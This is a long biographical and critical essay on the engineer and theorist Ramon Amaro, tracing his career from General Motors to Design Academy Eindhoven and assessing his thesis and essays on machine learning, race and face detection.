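# Ramon Amaro: from engineering to the theory of machine learning and race

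## Education, posts and present role in the institutional records

Ramon Amaro is an engineer, theorist and curator who writes about machine learning and race. He studied mechanical engineering at the University of Michigan, then worked for a carmaker and later for an engineering society in the United States. He went on to do a master's in sociological research and a doctorate in Britain. His book *The Black Technical Object* appeared in 2023. From September 2025 until February 2026 he was creative director of Design Academy Eindhoven, a design school in the Netherlands.

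In machine learning, a system derives its rules from example data, called the training set, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. To build a face detector, engineers collect many photographs, mark where the faces are, and let the system adjust itself until its predictions match the marks. If most of the photographs show white people, the detector tends to miss darker faces, and engineers usually respond by adding more darker faces to the training set. Amaro starts from the same failure but disputes this fix because he thinks it leaves in place the racial standard by which the system recognises anyone at all. He draws on Black study, a tradition of thought that starts from Black life and experience and does not treat them as a deviation to be explained.

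In 2017 the Nieuwe Instituut in Rotterdam, the Dutch national institute for architecture, design and digital culture, gave Amaro a research fellowship for "Visualising Race/Decolonising Design", a project on face detection and surveillance. He proposed that these technologies make Black people visible to those in power, and that artists and designers might put the same visibility to political use. Few people with an engineering degree were arguing this at the time. According to the institute's *Jury Report Call for Fellows 2017*, the jury chose his project and two others from 176 entries and called it "highly original work" on a subject that computer science and software studies had barely begun to discuss. The jurors came mostly from art, architecture and performance, so they were better placed to judge the proposal than the state of computer science. They were also judging a plan, months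 before Amaro took up residence. Still, the report shows that they were drawn to a theory of race that dealt with the technology itself, and to the applicant's "supporting experiences".

### Michigan, General Motors and the engineering society

Those experiences are hard to date. The earliest dated record is a notice of 30 March 2015, in which the journal Big Data & Society (2015) announced Amaro as an assistant editor who would help with communications, new programming and social media. It lists a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the University of Michigan, Ann Arbor, and a master's in sociological research from the University of Essex. It also lists two earlier jobs, as a quality design engineer at General Motors and as a policy manager in the Alternative Fuels Division of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the main American professional body for mechanical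 engineers.

The notice's last sentence switches to the first person ("Prior to my doctoral research"), which suggests that Amaro drafted it. He probably wrote most of the later biographies too, since festivals and art schools tend to print what a guest sends them. For example, the biography in *Ramon Amaro*, from the digital art magazine Right Click Save, matches the one in Nieuwe Instituut's *Call for Fellows 2023 pre-selection jury* almost word for word. The six or so institutions that list General Motors and ASME as his employers are therefore most likely repeating Amaro's own account. He has kept to it for ten years and nothing in the record contradicts it, but it does not come from either employer.

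The order of events also comes from Amaro. In Design Academy Eindhoven's *Meet DAE's new Creative Director* (2025), an interview for the school's website, he put General Motors first, then ASME, then sociology, then the doctorate. At General Motors he belonged to an experimental team that worked directly on the assembly line. At ASME he dealt with hydrogen, wind and solar power, and some crude oil. None of the biographies dates either job or either of the first two degrees. He had finished all of them by March 2015, but the public record does not date them more precisely.

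The records give Amaro different titles at ASME. He is "policy manager" in the 2015 notice and "programmes manager" in *Ramon Amaro* from transmediale, the Berlin festival of art and digital culture. The Dutch Art Institute's *Ramon Amaro*, which contains the fullest list of his posts, gives "Engineering Program Manager". These could be three names for one job or successive jobs. He speaks of engineering policy, which fits the 2015 wording best.

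The records also differ on his first degree, and this discrepancy matters slightly more. Amaro told Design Academy Eindhoven that he had studied automotive engineering. Every biography that names the subject gives mechanical engineering, so "automotive" is presumably shorthand for the work the degree led to. Another interviewer, the curator Ilga Minjon, wrote in Nieuwe Instituut's *To Resist the Temptation of Coherence* that he had studied "mechanical engineering and computer technology". Computer technology appears in no other record. Amaro's formal technical training is therefore in engineering, and his standing as a critic of machine learning does not rest on a computer science degree or any documented job building such systems.

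### Goldsmiths and University College London

By March 2015 Amaro was a doctoral researcher at the Centre for Cultural Studies at Goldsmiths, University of London. Big Data & Society described his research as covering the ethics of machine learning and artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mathematical modelling. The description did not mention race, which was the whole subject of the Rotterdam proposal two years later and appeared in the title of his thesis. In *Machine Learning, Sociogeny, and the Substance of Race*, Amaro (2019) interpreted machine learning through the work of Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism, who used "sociogeny" to mean the way a society produces a person's sense of self. Goldsmiths dates the thesis 31 July 2019, and its repository added it on 9 September.

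The biographies differ slightly on the field of Amaro's doctorate. The Dutch Art Institute gives it as philosophy of technology. The Utrecht art centre BAK gives it as philosophy, and its *Ramon Amaro* places the degree in the Department of Media, Communications and Cultural Studies, the successor to the centre where he began. The Goldsmiths record lists no field, only keywords that range from artificial neural networks to phenomenology. A philosophical thesis from a cultural studies department is consistent with all three.

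Amaro was teaching before he finished his PhD. Nieuwe Instituut's *Call for Fellows 2018* describes him as a PhD researcher and an associate lecturer at Goldsmiths in interactive media, critical theory and visual cultures. He had just completed a fellowship at the Rotterdam institute, which invited him back in spring 2018 as guest curator and jury member for its next round, on the burn-out of institutions as well as people.

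He then held a full lectureship in the Department of Visual Cultures. Biographies from transmediale and a Geneva school (HES-SO Genève's *Ramon Amaro*) both give him that title and treat his PhD as complete, so they date from 2019 at the earliest. The transmediale page also lists his courses: the master's subject "Conflicts & Negotiations" in the Centre for Research Architecture, and the undergraduate courses "Fact of Blackness" and "Space and Time".

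Minjon's interview gives Amaro a more senior position, "head of the Visual Cultures faculty at Goldsmiths", which is almost certainly a mistake. The interview is undated, but Minjon mentions that Amaro was preparing a lecture for transmediale, and the festival's biography lists him as a lecturer. In Britain that is a junior academic post, and the Dutch Art Institute describes it as assistant professor. Looking back in 2025 on what he called one of the defining moments of his career, Amaro also spoke of becoming "Lecturer in Visual Cultures at Goldsmiths" and didn't mention being head.

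His next post was at University College London (UCL), though the records conflict. The introduction to the Eindhoven interview describes Amaro as "Lecturer in Art and Visual Cultures of the Global South at Goldsmiths". The Dutch Art Institute lists two jobs, a lectureship in Visual Cultures at Goldsmiths and one in Art and Visual Cultures of the Global South at UCL. The Rotterdam institute's 2023 biography also places the Global South post at UCL.

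The lecturer title is UCL's, and the Eindhoven introduction mistakenly treats two jobs as one. Contemporary And's *Lecturer, Art and Visual Cultures of the Global South* advertised three full-time posts with exactly this title in UCL's Department of History of Art, to start on or before 1 September 2020. The advertisement names no candidates, so it doesn't prove that Amaro was hired in that round. But the posts were new, which makes a start before 2020 unlikely, and he has spoken of working in history of art departments. He had left UCL by the time of the 2023 biography.

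### The Hague and Rotterdam

Alongside his London posts, Amaro also worked in the Netherlands. He taught at the Royal Academy of Art in The Hague (KABK) during two separate periods. transmediale's biography lists him as a former visiting tutor in media theory there, and the academy's own page, *Ramon Amaro*, lists him as teaching Critical Theory and Methods on the Non Linear Narrative master's programme from 2022 to 2025. He also took part in events at the Dutch Art Institute in 2019, 2024 and 2025, and Minjon credits him with starting a Techno Resistance and Black Futures Festival.

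Amaro's longest Dutch connection is with the Nieuwe Instituut. It began with his fellowship from September 2017 to February 2018 and the guest curatorship that followed, and by 2023 he was on the staff as Senior Researcher in Digital Culture. On 7 October 2023 the institute opened -1, a gallery and laboratory for digital makers. Later profiles credit Amaro with founding it. Nieuwe Instituut's *Launch of -1* names Amaro and Ben Earl as the curators, and the Dutch Art Institute calls Amaro the lead curator.

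Amaro's two periods at one institute have caused some confusion. BAK lists Amaro as a lecturer at Goldsmiths and a senior researcher in Rotterdam at the same time, although the UCL post came between the two. Most likely, someone added the new title to an old biography without updating the rest. The answer to what Amaro does now depends on a page that may have been edited in the same way.

### Eindhoven, and the period since February 2026

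Design Academy Eindhoven announced Amaro as its new creative director in July 2025. He started on 1 September, succeeding the architect Joseph Grima, who had held the post since 2017 and, according to Dezeen's *Ramon Amaro appointed Design Academy Eindhoven creative director*, had served the maximum of two four-year terms. According to the school's press release, reproduced in Call for Curators' *Dr Ramon Amaro appointed as the new Creative Director*, Amaro also joined the Executive Board beside Raf De Keninck, who became general director and chair on the same day. Together they were to shape the school's artistic vision, teaching, research and strategy while it prepared to move to a new district of the city.

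The arrangement lasted five months. On 2 February 2026, Design Academy Eindhoven (2026) announced that Amaro had stepped down as creative director and vice chair of the Executive Board, "effective immediately". The Supervisory Board wrote that it respected his decision, and De Keninck took over his duties. The announcement gives no reason for his departure.

No successor was in place four months later. In a notice of 4 June, Design Academy Eindhoven (2026) divided part of the work between two temporary advisers. Martina Muzi took charge of art direction for the 2026 graduation show, and the designer Kiki van Eijk joined the steering group for the new campus. The boards were reconsidering the form of creative leadership and planned to have a profile for the role ready by September. This notice also gives no reason for Amaro's departure.

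Amaro's current role is uncertain. In April 2026, the KABK page described him, in the present tense, as Digital Ethics Consulting Manager at Sopra Steria (UK), the British arm of a European technology consultancy. If this is current, he has gone back to industry. The page describes his teaching in the past tense and gives 2025 as its end, so someone edited the text that year or later, which is some evidence that the job is current.

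But the page omits Eindhoven, which would be odd in a biography written after February 2026, even for a post that lasted five months. It also calls him a former research fellow of the Nieuwe Instituut, the title he held in 2017, and doesn't mention the senior post. Both omissions would make sense if the text dates from about 2022, after UCL and before his return to Rotterdam, and someone later added only the date his teaching ended. The consultancy job would then be an old one. The Nieuwe Instituut's 2023 biography counts against this reading, however, because it lists his earlier employers and has no consultancy between UCL and ASME.

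Neither explanation accounts for everything, and none of the other biographies mentions Sopra Steria. The job may well be real, but its dates are unknown, and Amaro's role since February 2026 is not firmly established.

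## How Amaro explains the path and sees AI

The institutional records list Amaro's jobs in order but not his reason for leaving engineering. He explained it himself in a July 2025 interview for the website of Design Academy Eindhoven, about seven weeks before he started working there. He was recalling work he had left at least ten years earlier. The interviewer, Nadine Botha, opened by asking how such varied experiences had shaped his perspective, and he answered with a connected story, as the question invited him to do.

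### The assembly line and energy policy

Amaro recalled that at General Motors he had to solve technical problems and think about the limits of what the factory could make, but the workers "were often not accounted for in that equation". He came to think that if nobody looked after the workers, nobody would look after the design either. For a quality engineer, this concerns the product as well as fairness. He added that he had lacked the language at the time to explain what he felt, so at least the wording of this account came later.

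In the engineering society's energy policy work, Amaro again met a gap between everyday life and both technology and policy, though he gave no example of a policy that went wrong because of it. He said this second encounter led him to sociology, to understand how people and technology relate.

This account of his motive is believable. He took a master's in sociological research after the two jobs, as an engineer who felt that his profession ignored people might well do. The account also shows what he wanted to stress in 2025, when he was about to help run a school that often emphasizes care. It can't show that his factory work led to his theory, because he named no incident or colleague, and nothing public from those years supports the connection.

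Race is also missing from both recollections. They are about workers and users whom engineers forget, while his theory is about a racial standard in how machines recognise people. The 2015 journal notice didn't mention race either. The two jobs may explain why an engineer took up sociology, but they don't explain why he turned to race, and he didn't explain that in Eindhoven.

In the earlier interviews, Amaro doesn't present his path as a career story. MACBA's *Son[i]a #293 Ramon Amaro* (2019) is an hour-long podcast from Barcelona's museum of contemporary art, and none of the eleven topics MACBA lists for it concerns his working life. Ilga Minjon's interview for Nieuwe Instituut, held some time after his doctorate, mentions his engineering degree but neither job. Amaro told Minjon that his work was about "personal transformations" and how a self comes into being. He resisted coherence, by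 which he means the demand that a person fit a stable, known pattern before a system can perceive them. He said that, as "a racialised body", he did not need to be present for a machine to put him in a category and form expectations of him.

Amaro explains his path by starting from categories in Minjon's earlier interview and from overlooked workers in the 2025 one. Both accounts can be true, but someone who read only the 2025 interview would think labour was the starting point of his work, and Minjon's interview omits that he held an engineering job.

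### Burn-out and "-1"

His earlier work did address labour, through the theme of burn-out. According to Nieuwe Instituut's *Application Report Call for Fellows 2018*, the research department and Amaro chose this theme together for the fellowships he guest-curated. The theme's starting point was that 40% of people in the Netherlands with job-related health problems in 2017 were over-stressed or burnt out. In its call for applicants, Nieuwe Instituut added a second sense of the term, in which something that burns out stops working but may also break open and make room for a different arrangement.

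The institute also applied this to its own field. It wrote that designers and researchers had long promoted the inclusion of excluded groups, yet the conditions that promised to reduce inequality still perpetuated it. This resembles Amaro's objection to adding more darker-skinned faces to a training set, but the call is unsigned, so he may not have written it.

Amaro was one of four jurors, under a chair from the institute, for a 2018 fellowship call that drew 138 entries. Nieuwe Instituut's *Call for Fellows Jury Report 2018* (2018) praised the three winners for treating burn-out as a structural matter and not just a mental health issue. Natalie Dixon proposed to use a family photo archive to recover women's exhaustion, which the usual history of burn-out omits. Malique Mohamud treated Rotterdam's evening shops as archives of diasporic life. Elisa Giuliano wanted to know whether the women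 who worked for Borsalino, an Italian hat maker, ever burned out. The company gave its largely female workforce a hat and a bicycle each, set up an early social security scheme, and used the women to advertise how progressive it was.

This is the closest match in the earlier record to the General Motors story, which is also about the people who make a well-made product. One jury vote is weak evidence about Amaro's memories, but it shows that he was dealing with the subject seven years before he spoke in Eindhoven about the assembly line.

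He also thought burn-out could change a person. He told Minjon that people with burn-out have to stop seeing the structures they are in as the only possibility, and that they make different decisions afterwards. Some surely do, but others go back to the same job or can't go back at all, and he gave no reason to think that burn-out usually frees people from those structures.

His later project at the institute was less bleak. In 2025 he said his task had been to help define digital culture. He didn't want to do this from above, so he worked "as a sociologist", looking at what people in the Netherlands were already making. Anyone can picture an architect, he said, but digital culture has no face, and people tend to think of corporations and platforms instead. He decided to show it in the basement space "-1", which presented coders, artists and toolmakers and their unfinished work. He also used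 the space to try out residencies and ways of teaching, and to look at gaps in funding.

The institute's own material largely supports this. Nieuwe Instituut opened the space with works in progress by its first four artists in residence. But its *Computational and Data Cultures*, which describes the research programme that uses the space, defines digital culture as the practices, behaviours, values and expressions that have emerged from the wide adoption of digital technology. Leaving the term open was Amaro's approach as a curator, and the institute evidently wasn't bound by it. He also reported a strong resistance to categories among Dutch practitioners. He values the same resistance in his theory, so he may have found it partly because he was looking for it.

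### Race in the university

In *Threshold Value*, an essay for the art platform e-flux, Amaro (2020) looked at what happens to race when British universities model their students. He knew the university as both student and lecturer, but the essay doesn't describe his own experience. It examines the software universities use to track students, arrange timetables and forecast recruitment, and the way managers turn the results into measures of satisfaction.

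The threshold of the title separates data that count for a given problem from what he calls "Othered data". Suppose a university trains a model on past applicants' race, background and place of residence to predict who will stay to the end of a course. The university can then single out students who fall below the threshold. A student who wants to leave because of racist abuse would appear in the model as a retention risk, and the abuse might not appear.

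Amaro's best example is the Guardian's university league table for 2020. It had gaps because of a partial boycott of the National Student Survey, which asks final-year students across Britain about their courses. The Goldsmiths Students' Union was among those boycotting the survey. Where figures were missing, the Guardian calculated a score from the university's remaining measures and its earlier performance, including the answers of earlier students. It listed any university missing no more than 40% of its data. Amaro worries that models routinely use the past to fill in the present in this way, which is bad for anyone who was treated badly in the past.

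The technical passages are weaker. He presents the boycott as a case of overfitting and underfitting, the terms for a model that follows its training data too closely or too loosely. But a boycott produces missing data, which is a different problem. He also ties thresholds to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, although ordinary classifiers routinely use thresholds too. The league table supports his point without these technical claims. His engineering training may lead readers to trust these passages more than they should.

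Amaro's criticism of Thomas Schelling is stronger. In 1969 Schelling, an economist, modelled segregation with black and white agents that move when they dislike the mix of their neighbours. Economists usually take the model to show that mild preferences can divide a city more sharply than anyone wanted. Amaro objects that it treats racial preference as natural and then measures the outcome as "Contentment", much as a university measures satisfaction. Schelling could fairly reply that he was isolating one mechanism, but a university that copied his method would have no way to record why people were discontented.

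The essay also describes a statistic differently from its source. Amaro writes that 26% of Black and minority ethnic students at Goldsmiths have "frequent experiences of overt racism" from white students and staff, citing a study by the Goldsmiths researcher Sofia Akel. Akel's *Insider-Outsider* (2019) reported that 26% of respondents had experienced racism from students and staff during their time there. Amaro added the word "frequent" and described everyone responsible as "white". Goldsmiths' summary of the findings, the *Insider-Outsider Report*, also gives the 26% figure without either word.

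The figure also doesn't represent all minority students. Akel surveyed 195 volunteers, so 26% is about 50 people, and wrote that the study was not meant to be representative. People with something to report may have been more likely to take part. Still, respondents described racial slurs and harassment, and a further 43% reported microaggressions (smaller, everyday slights). Amaro's argument about models doesn't depend on the number, so he had no need to strengthen it.

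Akel's study raises a harder problem for Amaro, because he is suspicious of universities that ask racialised people to offer themselves up for analysis through questionnaires and surveys. The study was itself a survey, yet in *College takes action to address race study findings*, Goldsmiths responded by promising mandatory racial awareness training for all staff and a review of how it handled complaints. These were only promises, and the survey wasn't the only pressure on the university. Students had just occupied Deptford Town Hall, the main administration building, for 137 days, and had also demanded anti-racist training.

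Amaro prefers the occupation as a model. The students shared food, organised their own classes and ran the building without a hierarchy. In his view, they took over the care that the university claimed to provide. He may be right that this changed more than a survey could, but the survey recorded students who might never have joined an occupation, and he doesn't consider that use of data.

### From the Wizard of Oz to artificial general intelligence

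Amaro wants people to be less in awe of algorithms. In Minjon's interview he compared machine learning to the Wizard of Oz, who turns out to be an ordinary man in a machine that makes him look enormous. Behind the curtain, Amaro said, there is someone "sitting at a table with a bunch of maths". He is interested in the travellers' next thought, that if the wizard can sit in that machine, so can they. He also imagined a crowdfunded submarine that cuts the Atlantic internet cables with a giant bolt cutter. He allowed that someone might repair them, but his point was that people underestimate what they could do if they stopped thinking of the system as untouchable.

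The comparison helps dispel AI's mystique but describes machine learning less well. The wizard knows what his levers do, whereas engineers often can't say why a trained system gave a particular answer, so pulling back the curtain may not reveal much. Taking the wizard's seat also requires data and computers that few people have.

In the same interview he complained that engineers now tell the algorithm "Be like us!" without wanting to deal with the problems of "us". By contrast, he said, scientists in the 1970s and 1980s mostly let algorithms be themselves. This history is doubtful, since many of the best-known AI programs of those decades copied the rules of human specialists. His complaint is sounder than his history, because a machine that faithfully resembles a racist society will be racist too.

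By 2025 Amaro had widened his criticism. He told Botha that "a very small group of people" had decided that humanity must pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. He said they had pushed AI tools into daily life so forcefully that nobody could run a search or buy groceries without training a model. He named no one and gave no evidence, and the claim about groceries is an exaggeration. He had heard a different account that May, when he interviewed the artist Lawrence Lek at Tate Modern in London for *Lawrence Lek in Conversation* (2025). In Right Click Save's transcript, *The artist imagines AI futures defined by empathy with Ramon Amaro*, Lek said that AI had spread through cheap monthly subscriptions and that everyone was using it, often without admitting it. A few companies can choose the direction of research, but Amaro's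 account leaves out the millions of people who choose to use the product.

His answer to the small group was that people need "both a right of refusal and a right of communion" with these technologies, and that they should take what serves them and leave the rest. He had already discussed engagement in 2019, when the topics of his MACBA conversation included our "coparticipation" with machine learning and a call for "techno-resistance". In outtakes from that conversation, MACBA's *Son[i]a #293. Ramon Amaro Deleted scenes*, he even saw great potential in generative adversarial networks, pairs of systems in which one makes images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

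If nobody can shop without training a model, people can't refuse simply by making better choices, and a right of refusal would need someone with the power to enforce it. Amaro didn't say who that would be. He has made no known public statement on AI safety, alignment or regulation.

Amaro was more specific about education. He thought that teachers who say they fear AI are asking what future they have, and that their deeper fear is about agency. He therefore thought a design school should neither become fully digital nor retreat into nostalgia. Some students would work with AI and others with physical materials. He didn't think the workshop could be a refuge from computing, because making things now depends on servers too, and a school that defends making has to face the servers' environmental impact. He wanted designers to stop responding to AI and create conditions in which AI "responds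 to us — to our values", but he didn't return to his earlier question about the problems of "us".

Amaro even welcomed the threat, arguing that people transform under pressure. He had made the same argument about burn-out, but it is hard to reconcile with his General Motors story, in which neglecting workers was bad for everyone. In Minjon's interview, which covered police violence and predictive policing, he had described hope as "just refusing to lose". In Eindhoven he did not discuss policing, and he called the entanglement of making and technology "a fantastic opportunity".

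## The theory in the doctoral thesis and the essay "As if"

Amaro's academic texts set out the theory he arrived at, but they don't explain why he turned to race either. Half a year before his Rotterdam fellowship began, Amaro (2017) wrote in *Thursday Night Live! Decolonising Design II with Ramon Amaro* that machines may not understand racism "but they can be racist". His main evidence was a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. She found that Google's advertisements suggested an arrest record more often beside "Black-sounding" names than beside "white-sounding" ones, even when the person had no record.

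Later in the same essay he wrote that machines "themselves are not racist" but reproduce the racism of people. He didn't settle which view he held. The difference matters because if a machine only repeats what people do, better data might fix it.

The essay is fairly hopeful about technology. Amaro retold Frantz Fanon's account of radio in the Algerian war, in which the resistance first boycotted French broadcasts and then, by the end of 1956, ran its own station. He also described clothing printed with eyes and mouths that flood face recognition software with false faces. But he thought such tricks "remain within the field of representation", meaning that people who use them are still contesting how a machine represents them. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning, Sociogeny, and the Substance of Race*, is his long attempt to move beyond that contest over representation.

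The title page of the thesis is dated April 2018, more than a year before the date in Goldsmiths' repository. Matthew Fuller and Luciana Parisi supervised the thesis, and Adrian Mackenzie and Ezekiel Dixon-Román examined it. All four study computing from the humanities or social sciences. Amaro proposes that racism in a system's output may be a symptom of an exclusion much older than the technology, rather than "a problem of mathematics".

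### Fanon and Wynter

The argument starts with Fanon's idea of sociogeny. Freud explained neurosis through the development of the individual, which he thought repeated the development of the species. Fanon, who treated patients under colonial rule, objected that this left out society. He argued that a Black person could fall ill from living in a world that treated whiteness as the normal human condition, whatever had happened in their childhood.

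Amaro follows Fanon's criticism of Hegel and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Hegel held that people become conscious of themselves when someone else recognises them, and that even a slave gains a self through work. Fanon replied that recognition is one-sided in a colony, where the white man looks at others and defines them but nobody defines him in return. Merleau-Ponty held that we develop a sense of our own body through exchange with the world. Fanon answered that he also had to carry a second body, which white people had made for him out of "a thousand details, anecdotes, and stories". A white child who cried out in fear at the sight of him was seeing that second body.

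This resembles what Amaro told Minjon about machines, which form expectations of him before he is present. But in the thesis Amaro departs from Fanon, whom he reads as saying that classification causes alienation. Amaro wants to break that link. He argues that people are always more than their category, and that the pressure of misrecognition can itself prompt a new sense of self. This view is more hopeful than Fanon's but less well supported, because Fanon drew on clinical work and the thesis reports no interviews or cases of its own.

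Amaro draws on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican philosopher and novelist, to explain who set the standard. In her history, Renaissance humanists replaced the ideal Christian with a secular figure, "Man", who was in fact a white European man. Science later replaced God as the authority that placed him at the top. Wynter explains why this arrangement lasts using autopoiesis, a term from biology for a system that keeps producing its own parts. A society organised around Man produces knowledge that ranks people by their distance from him, and that knowledge then justifies the society.

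Wynter also draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that "man" and "woman" seem to name fixed substances only because people keep arranging attributes into a coherent sequence. Amaro applies this argument to race. Skin colour, features and supposed character come to look like signs of one underlying thing, which he calls the fictive substance of race. The demand for coherence, which he resisted in Minjon's interview, has the same source.

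### From the average man to the classifier

Fanon and Wynter say little about where the measurements came from, so the thesis turns to the history of statistics. Amaro relies mainly on the philosopher Ian Hacking and the sociologist Tukufu Zuberi. Around 1685 Leibniz proposed a central statistical office to the Prussian state, because he thought a state's power lay in its population. In 1741 the demographer Johann Süssmilch found a steady ratio of boys to girls in parish records and attributed it to God's design. In both cases, counting people served an existing authority.

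The important figure is Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician. When astronomers measure a star's position many times, their errors form a bell curve around the true value. Quetelet applied the same curve to human beings, treating the average man as the true value and everyone else as a deviation from him. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, cared less about the average than about improving on it, so he ranked people by heredity. Amaro also includes the slave ship *Zong*, whose crew threw 132 living people overboard in 1781 so that the owners could claim insurance on them. That case involves prices rather than averages, but it is the clearest example of what he fears, a calculation in which people count only as quantities.

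In a later essay in *Artificial Intelligence*, Amaro also discusses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of its happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). A juror who voted guilty in eight trials out of ten would have a 9/12, or 75%, chance of voting guilty in the next. Amaro objects that Laplace treated human decisions as instances of a natural law. The rule does assume that the trials are alike, which is reasonable for coin tosses but doubtful for criminal cases.

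The history needs checking. Both the thesis and the later essay "As if" credit the "average man" to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, after whom the bell curve is named. Historians usually credit Quetelet, as does the passage from Hacking that Amaro quotes right afterwards. Amaro says that Quetelet had little interest in averaging height and weight, though the body mass index was long known as the Quetelet index. He also lists Hume, Paley and Rousseau, who all died before Darwin was born, among the thinkers who adopted Darwin's thesis.

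None of this casts doubt on the link between early statistics and eugenics, which is well documented. I worry more about the inference from it, since a method's origins don't show what it does today. Zuberi wanted to reform statistics from within, by having researchers stop treating race as biology and develop "better measures of social and economic processes". Amaro quotes the passage with apparent approval, but doesn't say why the same reform couldn't work for machine learning.

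His answer has to lie in how the systems work. Amaro chose a deliberately non-mathematical approach, but he reproduces one definition from a 1984 textbook by Leo Breiman and colleagues. A learning sample is a list of past cases:

L = {(x₁, j₁), …, (x_N, j_N)}

In each pair, x is what someone measured and j is the class the case belonged to. The thesis describes the x values as natural numbers, but they can be any set of measurements. For a bank, x might be a past applicant's income and debts, and j might be whether the applicant repaid the loan. The bank then applies the learned rule to new applicants.

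The key point for Amaro's argument is that the classes are set before anyone applies. A simple classifier with two classes has no output for an applicant who fits neither. This is the closest the thesis comes to finding the demand for coherence in the mathematics itself. The restriction is partly a design choice, since engineers can add an "unsure" class or pass doubtful cases to a person, but applicants seldom have a say in that choice.

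The chapter on calculus is less convincing. A neural network has many adjustable weights, and the training program uses derivatives to estimate how the error will change if a weight moves slightly. Amaro traces the derivative to Leibniz, who believed that God had placed the simple substances of the world in harmony. Amaro suggests that this view neglects difference and that neural networks inherit the neglect. But Newton developed calculus independently, and an engineer can use a derivative without believing any of Leibniz's metaphysics.

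### What the engineer's training contributes

The thesis takes its method, reverse engineering, from mechanical engineering. An engineer predicts what a product should do, then models it, takes it apart and tests how it actually performs. Amaro combines this with an essay by Frank Apunkt Schneider and Günther Friesinger, who see reverse engineering as a "user rebellion" against technology that only specialists may open. Users who understand the construction plan can rebuild the technology to suit themselves.

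Amaro organises the last chapter accordingly, under "Open and disassemble" and "Rebuild". He treats sociogeny as a mechanism with components and Fanon as its designer. He then takes apart Wynter's account of Man, the history of data, the learning algorithm and the derivative, each time looking for the part that drives the one before. Reading philosophy as an engineer would gives a sprawling thesis a clear order.

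But almost everything he takes apart is an idea. An engineer would also test actual performance, and Amaro tests no trained model or data set in the main argument. This may be why he seems unsure how much to claim. In the introduction he argues that machine learning revives racial ranking at a new rate. His evidence better supports the fourth chapter, where he writes that he does not imply that machine learning "has amplified or disrupted colonial operation" and that such claims need further investigation.

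Amaro also develops his alternative less fully than his critique. He calls it a brief framework for future research and the whole thesis exploratory, and despite his years in industry, he doesn't offer a design for a different machine. He draws on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, for whom a being is always still taking form, to suggest that a fragmented self may already be coherent on its own terms.

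### The Aspire Mirror

The following year, in *As if*, Amaro (2019) discussed an actual device, the Aspire Mirror, which Joy Buolamwini built in 2016 as a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. The Mirror shows viewers their own reflection, altered according to what inspires them. To do this, the software must first detect and track the viewer's face. It couldn't detect Buolamwini's until she put on a white mask, and she had already had the same problem with an earlier system.

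Buolamwini blamed a training set without enough diversity. She called the result the "coded gaze", because people build their own views into the systems they make, and she proposed to "code with a universal gaze" instead. Amaro agrees that the lack of diversity is urgent, but he objects that her remedy "reinforces the presupposition that coherence and detectability are necessary components" of people's relations with technology. Under that remedy, the Mirror would include her only if she were coherent and detectable to the system.

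Amaro reads the episode through Fanon. Buolamwini knew herself as a coder, but she had to change her appearance before her own device would detect her. In Amaro's words, she was undetectable "and therefore non-existent" to the machine. He calls what arises from this encounter between person and system the "black technical object", and he asks whether it could exist without seeking the system's recognition.

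Yet the essay contains a good reason not to treat detection as recognition. Amaro quotes the philosopher Johanna Seibt, who argues that calling something a person means taking on obligations towards it, much as making a promise does. Nobody can promise "somewhat", or act "as if" they had promised. A face detector takes on no obligations, so it neither recognises a person by drawing a box around a face nor denies that there is one by failing to. The failure becomes serious when someone makes a job, a border crossing or an arrest depend on the detector's output.

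### How a shape model pulls faces towards the average

The Mirror used commercial face-tracking software that marks 68 points on the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the head. One of its components was an Active Shape Model, a method for fitting a flexible outline to an object in an image. Amaro describes it in words, but the equation is short and makes his argument easier to judge:

x = x̄ + Pb

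Here x is the list of point positions for one face, and x̄ is the average shape in the training set. Each column of P is a way in which the training faces tended to vary, such as a wider jaw together with a lower mouth, and b lists how much of each variation to add. The program starts from the average face, searches near each point for a better match in the image, and calculates the weights b that come closest to those matches. It repeats the last two steps until the outline stops changing.

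The weights also have limits, because otherwise the outline could bend into something that isn't a face. Engineers usually keep each weight within three standard deviations of zero, as measured in the training set. If the standard deviation for one variation is 2, the limit is 6. If a real face needs a weight of 9, the program reduces it to 6 and draws a face closer to the average than the one in front of the camera.

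This calculation illustrates what Amaro means by coherence. The model reproduces faces within the range set by its training data and alters the rest to fit that range. But the calculation also supports Buolamwini's remedy. If engineers add more varied faces and the standard deviation rises to 3, the limit rises to 9 and the face fits exactly, so the remedy works for that person. Someone who needs a weight of 12 is still pulled back to 9, so Amaro is right that a limit remains, though it now affects fewer people.

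The example does not explain why the Mirror failed. An Active Shape Model constrains shape, not skin tone, and it normally runs only after another program has found a face. Face detection may have failed because of poor contrast in dim light, which a white mask would have improved. But the mask also replaced her features with simpler ones, so its effect doesn't show whether contrast or facial shape caused the failure. Amaro says that common face detection libraries are trained mainly on white faces, which is plausible, but he gives no figures for this library, and its full list of algorithms is a trade secret.

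### Inclusion or refusal

The best argument for inclusion is that errors hurt people now, including people who never asked to be recognised by a machine. Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the problem famous in 2018 with *Gender Shades*, an audit of three companies' software for classifying faces by gender. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

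Those products belong to the past, but the gap remains in some systems. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face-search software that police used with their national database, and the results came out in December 2025. At a low matching threshold, searches for people who weren't in the test database produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. A woman whom the police wrongly pick out this way needs a lower error rate, or a police force that doesn't use the software. Being indifferent to how machines describe her doesn't help her.

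Citing a BBC report, Amaro writes that 2,451 of 2,685 "matches" by South Wales Police were false. That is correctly calculated as 91%, but it is a share of the alerts, not of the people scanned. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. A system that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will raise about 110 alerts, and 91% of them will be false. A fairly accurate system looking for very few people could therefore produce Amaro's figure. The figure also doesn't show whether errors differed by race, because it doesn't divide the false matches by group.

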